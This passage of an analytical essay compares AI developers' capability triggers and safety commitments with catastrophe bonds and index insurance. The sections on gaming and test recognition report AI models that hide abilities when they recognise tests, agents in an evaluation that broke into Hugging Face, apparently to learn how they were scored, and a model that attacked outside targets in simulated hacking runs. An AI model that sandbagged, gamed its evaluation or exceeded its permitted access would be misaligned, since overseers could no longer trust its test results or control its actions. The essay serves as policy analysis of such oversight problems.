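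Timing is another weakness. METR began the May review on March 6 and published it nine weeks later. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review didn't cover. The two later reviews came out 67 and 83 days after the August report. Mexico could wait months for its money because the amount it was owed didn't grow in the meantime, whereas a company may have replaced the model before the reviewer finishes. Anthropic's policy lets it decide before hearing from the reviewers, although the company says it will try to complete reviews earlier in the process.

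Anthropic's policy may soon require an outside review for the first time. In November 2026 the company told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on models it expected to build. The review will be compulsory if a model Anthropic already has counts as "highly capable", which is unclear, and the next Risk Report withholds important evidence.

Anthropic has also promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside reviewers usually get. Anthropic (2026) plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support this work, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. As the company describes the role, evaluators would not have the authority to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

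## How can a trigger be gamed, and what prevents it?

A measurement can be wrong because the instrument is poor or because someone with money at stake has interfered with it. Interference is an old problem with insurance contracts that pay for losses, and insurers call it moral hazard. An insured party may take less care, or claim more, when someone else bears the cost.

Suppose a catastrophe bond covers an insurer's hurricane losses above $1 billion, and a storm produces about $950 million of claims. If the insurer's adjusters are 6 percent more generous than usual, the total reaches $1.007 billion and the investors start to pay. From then on, the insurer can please its customers by approving doubtful claims at the investors' expense. A contract can limit this by making the insurer keep a share of every loss, but the investors still have to trust the insurer. Some policyholders also lie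 about their losses. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Kansas, in *Kansas farmer pleads guilty to crop insurance fraud*, describes a man who claimed that severe weather had destroyed crops he had in fact sold.

A parametric trigger removes most of these temptations. An insurer can't lower a hurricane's central pressure, and approving doubtful claims doesn't increase its payout. The buyer also still has a reason to limit the damage. A farmer with US rainfall insurance gets paid in a dry season even if the grass grows reasonably well, so neglecting it brings no reward (The Colorado Sun, 2024). But because the payout depends on a rain gauge, a farmer with access to the gauge could tamper with it.

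### Tampering with rain gauges and thermometers

The US rainfall program divides the land into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four reliable weather stations. A farmer chooses two important months and a threshold, such as 80 percent of normal rainfall, and the policy pays if less rain falls. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado reports in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* that two Colorado farmers and their helpers stopped gauges from recording rain between July 2016 and June 2017. They covered the gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone or cut their wires, and had collected about $3 million by the end of that June.

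Nobody would need to block many gauges. If the index were a simple average of four stations and normal rain fell on all of them, one blocked gauge would be enough:

(100 + 100 + 100 + 0) ÷ 4 = 75 percent of normal

With ten stations, the average would be 90 percent and the policy would not pay. Using the median of the four stations would also prevent the fraudulent payout, because the median would still be 100 percent.

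The first sign of tampering was that storms kept passing over gauges that recorded nothing. Technicians filed more than a dozen repair tickets. The Colorado Sun reports that the local weather office didn't suspect tampering until it heard from crop insurance investigators, who had seen warning signs in the claims. A farmhand who had blocked gauges later became a whistleblower. He said the fraud went back to at least 2010, but prosecutors ran into legal time limits when they looked at other years.

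The two farmers went to prison for two and six months and agreed to pay $6.6 million, including $3.1 million in restitution. If the fraud brought in $3.1 million, and prison is left out of the sum, it would have been profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught was below:

3.1 ÷ 6.6 = 47 percent

A more recent case involves bets on the temperature in Paris, though the tampering is only suspected. Polymarket, a prediction market, used a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. On April 15, 2026, the temperature at the station rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the high would not be 18°C, which had been the day's high until the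 jump. A similar jump had occurred on April 6.

Ruben Hallali, whose firm certifies parametric insurance for clients at the airport, was among those who reported the readings to the national weather service, Météo-France. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a police complaint. The jump also stood out against readings from another sensor in Paris, and local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, according to Michigan Public (2026). The police were still investigating in late April.

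The bets on those two days came to about $1.4 million, far less than a $200 million bond, but they reportedly depended on a single sensor near the edge of the airport (Euronews, 2026). Polymarket then switched to a station at another Paris airport, so the bets still depended on one site.

In both cases people found the problem by comparing the reading with other evidence, such as the clouds overhead, another station or an unusual flow of money. Hurricane data can be checked in a similar way. Even when the US National Hurricane Center relied on a storm chaser's barometer, it could compare his reading with others. When a company designs and runs a capability test by itself, outsiders have much less to check the result against.

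### How a developer could stay below a threshold

An AI developer controls more of the measurement than the farmers did. It usually chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and how much effort to put into elicitation. It could lower a model's score by reducing the token limit, without changing the model itself. Anterola and colleagues add that competition can make this worse, because a company with a weak or uncheckable trigger puts pressure on its rivals to match it.

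The documented cases, such as Anthropic's weak elicitation in some early tests and its one-sided follow-up to the 2026 staff survey, don't show that anyone tried to avoid a trigger. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 also fell below California's compute threshold, but the company has asked lawmakers to lower that threshold, which suggests it wasn't deliberately staying below it.

A developer could also time a release to avoid a trigger based on the pace of progress. So far this is only a possibility. Under the rule that Anterola and colleagues propose, the trigger is five times a baseline of 16.4 index points a year. Suppose a company has a model that is 30 points better than its last one and is ready after 100 days. The company can release it then or wait another 34 days:

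- Release after 100 days: 30 ÷ 100 × 365 ÷ 16.4 = 6.7 times the baseline
- Release after 134 days: 30 ÷ 134 × 365 ÷ 16.4 = 4.98 times the baseline

The delay doesn't harm the public, but the company can use the model for its own research during it, which is the danger the rule is meant to catch. Counting from the day the model first reached its score would fix this, but only the company knows that date.

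Training towards a measure is harder to classify as gaming, because developers usually want high scores. The common worry is contamination, where test material ends up in the training data. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version. If contamination had produced the first score, a trigger based on that score would have gone off falsely.

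A developer needs a low score to avoid a trigger, but its commercial interests give it some reason not to fake one. A company that hid its model's programming ability would have trouble selling it to programmers. Commercial interests don't discourage developers from hiding skills that few customers want, such as making pathogens, or from worsening perplexity, which Kaplan thinks they could do easily.

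Tests of good behavior have the opposite problem, since a developer wants its model to do well on them and can train it on similar scenarios. Six days after publishing its safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify which tests the company had built after training. OpenAI also added that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

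### When a model recognises the test

An AI model that recognises a test may hide an ability or behave better than it otherwise would, so a trigger could miss a real danger. A trigger based on a hurricane's pressure avoids this problem because the pressure is the same whether or not a plane is measuring it.

Measurements from 2026 show that models often recognize tests, although the rates depend on the method. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning included comments about being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Anthropic reported in June that such comments were significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but that test awareness had so far affected behavior only modestly.

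A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5. Researchers can look for signs of this in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises one such analysis, in which Claude Mythos Preview seemed to suspect a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral tests.

Unspoken awareness matters because it can greatly change what a good result means. If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, then:

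misbehavior when unaware = measured misbehavior ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.2 percent of test runs, and only when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. If it recognises half the tests, it misbehaves in 0.4 percent of the rest, but if it recognises 99 percent of them, that rate is 20 percent. The model's comments give only a rough minimum for the share it recognises. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, therefore said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

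Test awareness can also produce false triggers. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, but its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the result overstates the danger. The Institute had not determined whether this was the case, and it noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

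For capability thresholds, deliberate underperformance is the greater worry. OpenAI conceded that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer. This doesn't show that Astra has held back on a test of dangerous abilities. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded in August that the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

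A test can become useless if the model recognises it as a test. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of behavioral tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. A commitment that relied on those tests would have needed a rule for what to do if they produced no valid result.

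### Defenses and what they cost

Index insurance already uses several defenses against gaming. The defenses for AI triggers that have no counterpart in insurance mostly deal with a developer or a model that can adapt to the test.

| Defense | What it makes harder | Main cost | Counterpart in bonds or index insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | Choosing easy tests, hiding bad results | Time and access to secrets | Weather agencies and calculation agents |
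| Fixed budgets and settings | Weak elicitation, selective repeats | Settings go out of date | Data source and formula fixed in the contract |
| Undisclosed test items | Training towards the test | Outsiders can't inspect the items | None |
| Several indicators | Manipulating a single measure | More testing, and conflicts between results | Multiple stations and multiple triggers |
| Estimates of what better elicitation would add | Understating an ability | Disputes about the estimate | None |
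| Penalties for misreporting | Lying about results | Investigations and lawsuits | Fraud law |
| Whistleblower channels | Hiding what employees know | Leaks and mistaken accusations | Rewards under US law, outside the contract |

Independent measurement works better for storms than for AI. A weather agency measures storms anyway and needs nobody's permission, but AI testers depend on the developer for access. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI's premises, and their report had to include a statement about redactions.

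When testers use the public version of a model, its safeguards can also affect the results. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked some test questions, which testers could either count as failures or let the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of its tasks. A trigger therefore has to specify which version of the model counts and whether its safeguards are on.

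The exact instructions affect the score even more. When the AI Security Institute told Astra more explicitly that internet access was off limits, the share of runs with malicious actions fell from 12 percent (60 of 499) to 0.4 percent (2 of 500). A developer that can choose the wording after seeing some results can almost choose the score. Fixing the wording beforehand prevents this, but any mistake in the test then remains until the next scheduled revision.

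Using several indicators helps only with the right rule for combining them. If three tests must all show danger, as with the conditions in the pandemic bonds, a developer can block the trigger by suppressing one result. If any one test is enough, it has to suppress all three, but false triggers become more common. With three independent tests that each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

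1 − 0.95³ = 0.14, or 14 percent

Requiring two of the three tests is a reasonable compromise. The chance of a false trigger falls to 0.7 percent, and if someone manipulates one test, the other two can still set off the trigger.

Testers can also adjust a score upwards to allow for weak elicitation. Suppose a model completes an average of 14 steps of the simulated company attack with a low token limit. If a higher limit could improve this by 59 percent, the largest gain the AI Security Institute found, the cautious estimate is:

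14 × 1.59 = 22 steps

That is the average for the first models that sometimes finished the attack, so a cautious tester would treat this model as one that might finish it too. The company can reasonably object that its model may improve less, and the best way to settle the argument is to run the longer test. Catastrophe bonds don't have this problem, because nobody needs to estimate how strong a hurricane could have been.

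Penalties work only if they are large enough for the chance of getting caught. To make cheating unprofitable:

penalty > gain from cheating ÷ chance of getting caught

If an honest report would delay a product and cost a company $200 million, and outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering a false one, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter a false report. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, the penalty only has to exceed $400 million. The company also has to report specific facts that can be checked, such as the number of attempts, the token limit and every score. It is very hard to prove that a "holistic judgment" that a model is below the threshold was dishonest.

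Whistleblowers make gaming more likely to be discovered, because employees know about discarded test runs and half-hearted elicitation. The Colorado farmhand's account matched what the farmers later admitted, even though he had taken part in the fraud and extorted money from one of them. His estate received about $500,000 from the settlement under a US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Breaking a voluntary safety commitment doesn't usually take money from the government, so an employee who reports it may risk a lot with no prospect of a reward.

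#### Should the test be public?

Investors can study the boxes and pressure thresholds in Jamaica's bond without affecting whether a storm meets them. Publishing an AI trigger in the same detail lets outsiders check it, but also lets the developer prepare for it. The test questions may end up in a future model's training data.

The best compromise is to publish the rule and keep the questions secret. A company would announce what it is measuring, the threshold, the number of attempts, the token limit and the consequence. An independent testing body would hold the questions and publish each set after retiring it. It could also deposit a sealed copy before the test, to show later that it hadn't changed the questions to get a particular result.

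New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. Running an older model on both sets would show the difference, and a reset rule could adjust the threshold accordingly.

Secret questions can also show whether a developer has trained its model to do well on the familiar ones. When OpenAI tested whether Astra refuses dangerous requests, it took half the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data. If a model does much better on the familiar half, it has probably learned to handle the familiar attacker rather than dangerous requests in general.

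Keeping test questions secret gives the testing body more power, because outsiders can't judge the questions until it retires them. Secrecy also does little about test awareness, since a model can recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions.

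## What makes the promised consequence follow once a trigger fires?

Jamaica got its money after Hurricane Melissa because investors had handed it over before the storm. By contrast, an AI company whose model crosses a capability threshold still controls the model and the money, and still decides what to do next. Even with a clear threshold and a test that is run honestly, the promised precautions follow only if something makes the company take them.

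### Why a bond pays

In most catastrophe bonds, a trust holds the collateral, so neither the investors nor the sponsor can access it early. The World Bank keeps the proceeds of its bonds itself, without a separate trust, so Jamaica depended on the Bank's credit, which is among the best in the world.

Collateral can lose value, and before 2008 some bonds relied on an investment bank to make up any loss. Lehman Brothers did this for four bonds. When it collapsed in September 2008, all four lost value even though no disaster had triggered them. Sponsors and investors then mostly switched to simpler collateral, such as funds that hold short-term US government debt.

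The investors also have no part in deciding whether they lose money. Once the calculation agent reports that an event has met the trigger, the contract requires a payout, and an investor who disagrees has to go to court.

Neither side can rewrite the terms alone. A bond's documents typically let the issuer and the trustee fix an obvious mistake or unclear wording without asking investors, provided the fix doesn't harm them. To change the trigger, the payout or the maturity date, they need consent, often from the holders of a large majority of the principal and sometimes from every investor affected. If the rule were two-thirds and the 25 investors in Jamaica's 2026 bond held equal shares, 17 of them would have to agree. A government that wanted a looser trigger as a storm approached would therefore need 17 investors to accept a greater risk of losing their own money.

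Once a catastrophe bond's trigger fires, the payout goes ahead unless someone stops it, whereas a company's work on a model continues by default even after the model crosses a capability threshold.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set out what the company would do if a model needed the stricter ASL-3 protections and they were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or passing some questions to a weaker model. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the stricter security was in place. The company expected to need these stronger measures only rarely.

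The same policy let Anthropic change all of this without anyone else's consent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The current version keeps this procedure.

Anthropic had used that power to produce the May 2025 version, which removed sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who can get access to the systems that hold the weights, from the attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. It activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time that month. Anthropic explained that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get by defeating its filters than by stealing it. That is a reasonable argument about weapons, but Anthropic still made its own standard easier to meet just as the standard came into force. Under a bond's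 rules, it would have needed the other side's agreement.

The promise also had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if any rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

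### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic split its policy into the precautions it will take whatever its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections but no longer promised to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. The difference is largest for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

| | May 2025 policy | Current policy: Anthropic alone | Current policy: recommended for everyone |
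|---|---|---|---|
| Security | At least enough to stop theft by states | Ambitious security research projects and full records of AI development | Roughly enough to stop theft by states |
| Case for safety | A case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels | Risk Reports, with outside review | A strong argument that the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
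| If the safeguards aren't ready | No training or release | No fixed consequence | Ideally, a third party decides whether the argument is good enough |

Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its current policy therefore requires research projects, records and reports. The 2025 threshold was worded differently, so the same evidence might not have met it. If it had, Anthropic would have needed security against attacks by states before continuing.

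#### The reasons for the change

Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't keep the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements. RAND describes its highest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the best-resourced state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the policy's higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected the idea because it would go against the policy's purpose. The company could not count on governments for help either, because politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

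Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. GovAI reports that he argued sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of several companies later wrote that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

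#### For and against

GovAI's reviewers disliked the update at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise to pause and follow through, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. The reviewers thought the third option was best, and they had never expected Anthropic to pause anyway.

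The reviewers also saw a loss, because a company that stops work shows that it takes a danger seriously, and other companies and governments might respond. A company that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model would have much less effect. The reviewers feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and they noted complaints that Anthropic had let its promise look firmer than it was.

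Anthropic has replaced fixed requirements with a public list of safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to automate the search for flaws in its weapons filters well enough to match everything that outside participants in its bug bounty had found. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. So a public goal can produce useful work without an enforceable promise. But Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, whereas a pause matters most when safeguards prove harder than expected.

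Other critics were harsher. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It criticized Anthropic for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the dropped promise to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

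Anthropic's reasons don't fully justify what it did. They explain why a company might refuse to promise an indefinite pause while its rivals continue, but not why it couldn't promise a short pause or the less demanding measures GovAI suggests, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. A limited promise would have delayed Anthropic somewhat without stopping it from competing.

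### Promises that depend on competitors

The current policy contains two promises to delay, both in an appendix about competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
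- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good.

Under a third clause, if a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first promise will seldom apply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The second requires good evidence about every relevant rival. If there are four, and Anthropic has a 70 percent chance of getting that evidence about each, independently, the chance of getting it about all of them is:

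0.7⁴ = 0.24, or 24 percent

Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply if even one rival is careless or secretive. In the most likely case, several companies are close together and at least one is hard to judge, so Anthropic has not promised to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause anyway.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead starts with full safeguards and lets the company lower them if it confirms that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's old exception was similar, but didn't require Anthropic to remain more protective than the other developer.

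#### An example with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each choose between strict and relaxed safeguards every quarter. The table shows what each gains per quarter, in arbitrary units, with A's gain first.

| | B is strict | B is relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is relaxed | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains more by relaxing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore relax and get 1, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position in those terms.

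Now let each company promise to be strict for as long as the other is. If B secretly relaxes, it gains 4 a quarter until A notices and relaxes too, and 1 a quarter after that. Over eight quarters, where *n* is the number of quarters before A notices:

- B stays strict: 8 × 3 = 24
- B relaxes: 4*n* + (8 − *n*) = 8 + 3*n*

B does better by staying strict if A would notice B relaxing within five quarters. If the race will end in four quarters, staying strict is worth 12 and relaxing is worth 4 + 3*n* when A notices after *n* quarters, so B does better by staying strict only if A would notice within two. A matching promise therefore supports restraint when companies can see changes in each other's safeguards quickly compared with the time left in the race, and they have to notice sooner as AI development speeds up.

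If neither company can see what the other is doing, the outcome depends on what their commitments require by default. Under OpenAI's clause, a company with no evidence about its rival stays strict. Under Anthropic's second promise, such a company has no duty to delay, so both can relax without breaking their word. GovAI's reviewers also noticed that Anthropic had reversed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others were careless, and now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others are careful.

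Starting strict has its own weakness, because a company can be wrong about its rival. Suppose each company has a 10 percent chance every quarter of wrongly concluding that the other has relaxed, and neither ever becomes strict again. The chance that both are still strict after a year is:

(0.9 × 0.9)⁴ = 0.43, or 43 percent

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival limits how far safeguards can fall. If company A's safeguards rate 10 and company B's rate 4, A can drop to 5 but no further, and B can't use A's drop as a reason to go below 4. But each company judges whose safeguards are better, and each may sincerely prefer its own.

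### What the law adds

A law could replace these promises with duties that no company can cancel. The laws in California, New York and the European Union partly do this.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce it, for at most $1 million per violation. A fine that small won't deter a company that would lose hundreds of millions by delaying a product, but the lawsuit and publicity might, especially now that Anthropic is listed and its shareholders can also sue over misleading statements.

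SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the law enforces whatever the company currently promises. It may not cover the most ambitious promises, because companies can keep those in a separate document. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. A prosecutor might still use SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but proving that a company misled people is harder than proving that it missed a deadline.

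New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of the three, this comes closest to a consequence controlled by someone other than the company, but the Commission decides when to use these powers and doesn't have to act on any particular test result.

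#### Anthropic's leaked bill

The United States has no federal equivalent. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this was due to imprecise wording, which it would revise.

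A court is a better decision-maker than the chief executive because it is independent of the company. But the government would have had to prove that the danger was imminent, which is hard when a risk builds up gradually. If capability tests had given ambiguous results, as they often do, the government would probably have lost and the model would have stayed on sale.

Anthropic's public position has since become stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with risk assessments, mandatory testing and limits on self-improving AI. He wants the government to be able to use a well-defined administrative process to block both releases and internal training if they present "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). "Unacceptable" is a lower bar than "imminent", and an agency can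 usually act faster than a court.

Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would rather limit how much computing companies use for AI research, which is much easier to measure than safety.

Amodei also says that obeying safety laws shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that such liability is vital but isn't enough on its own. Like an indemnity trigger, liability pays only after the loss. After a large enough catastrophe, the company might not have the money, and nobody would have set any aside.

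None of this is close to becoming law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, although that could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January.

### Restraint without a trigger

Amodei's essay also announced that Anthropic had already postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new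 frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up.

Reports attribute other pauses in 2026 to an accident and to public pressure, and don't mention a capability threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the break-in at Hugging Face in July had forced OpenAI to pause training. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited later pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the employees' statement.

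The November delay resembles the pause in Anthropic's old policy, because the company found its safeguards inadequate for the next model and waited. But Anthropic had not published the standard it was trying to meet. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. If training starts on schedule, outsiders won't know whether the safeguards improved enough or the company just decided to stop waiting.

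They also cannot easily check that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake. That is plausible, but relying on an employee to speak out is a weaker safeguard than having a trustee hold the money.

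#### How much time it buys

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the path to very advanced AI, estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, Lifland reports. They think their model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and the company can use any improved methods when training begins.

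Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei proposes as a legal minimum would delay it by 126 days. Researchers lose little during each wait because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

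These estimates depend heavily on one model of how AI progress works, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The comparison between the two measures is more reliable, because the waiting period applies again to every new frontier model, while the training delay happens once. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

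#### Discretion or rules?

The November decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without a rule forcing it to. Anthropic acted before any known incident, with competitors only months behind, and gave up time that Amodei calls "very substantial". Having discretion also let it respond to a general worry about security that might not have triggered any capability threshold. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news, so investors didn't punish the company for the decision.

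It also weakens the case Anthropic made in February. If the company can stop training for six weeks while its rivals continue, it could have promised to do so whenever a model crossed a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready.

Such a promise would have been more useful than the same six-week delay made voluntarily. Rivals and governments can't plan around a pause they learn about afterwards, and a competitor deciding whether to show restraint needs to know what Anthropic will do next time. Anthropic also chose when to delay and for how long, and a rule would matter most when Anthropic would not have chosen the timing or the length itself.

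The 14-day wait is closer to a rule, because it has a condition and a fixed consequence. But Anthropic calls it an experiment, decides for itself which models advance the frontier, and can end it at any time.

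## Could catastrophe bonds be written on AI disasters themselves?

Two proposals from 2026 call for catastrophe bonds that cover harm caused by AI. Investors would set aside money in advance to compensate the victims of an AI disaster, and no company could take it back, whereas Anthropic can end its 14-day wait whenever it likes. The bonds wouldn't require developers to take any precautions, but under both proposals, their cost is expected to encourage safer behavior.

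### A bond priced by a safety index

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest that AI developers sponsor bonds through a special purpose vehicle, much as insurers do for hurricanes. Regulators could require a minimum amount of cover before licensing a developer. The coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on the Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of the developer's safety practices. Nobody has built this index yet, but Reti and Weil think it could draw on the work of existing testers such as METR and Apollo Research.

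They assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their principal a year. Investors would want that back, plus 4 to 6 times as much again for taking the risk:

- Low estimate: 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% a year
- High estimate: 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14% a year

If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support this much cover:

- At 14 percent: $50 million ÷ 0.14 = $357 million
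- At 10 percent: $50 million ÷ 0.10 = $500 million

Reti and Weil call this a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

At the starting size, the bonds would give developers a weak incentive to be safe. Suppose a poor rating raised a developer's coupon from 10 to 14 percent on $100 million of cover. The developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, which wouldn't be enough to make it delay a major product. Leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance.

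### A bond whose trigger the developer writes

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, Cambridge University Press, 2026) covers today's AI systems rather than future catastrophes. Its examples include a system that exploits a loophole in its instructions and one that keeps giving confidently wrong answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would choose which bad outcome its bond covers and set the threshold. The paper doesn't list triggers because even developers can't foresee everything an AI system might do, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. Auditors would rate the developer's risk management and its trigger, and investors would demand a higher yield if either was poor.

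They support this with a mathematical model of an investor who chooses between a safe asset and an AI bond. The bond loses everything if the AI system's impact is bad enough to meet the trigger. The model has two results:

- Investors accept a lower yield when they expect the system to have a better impact on average.
- They also accept a lower yield when they are more certain about its impact, provided the average they expect is better than the trigger level. More certainty makes very bad outcomes seem less likely.

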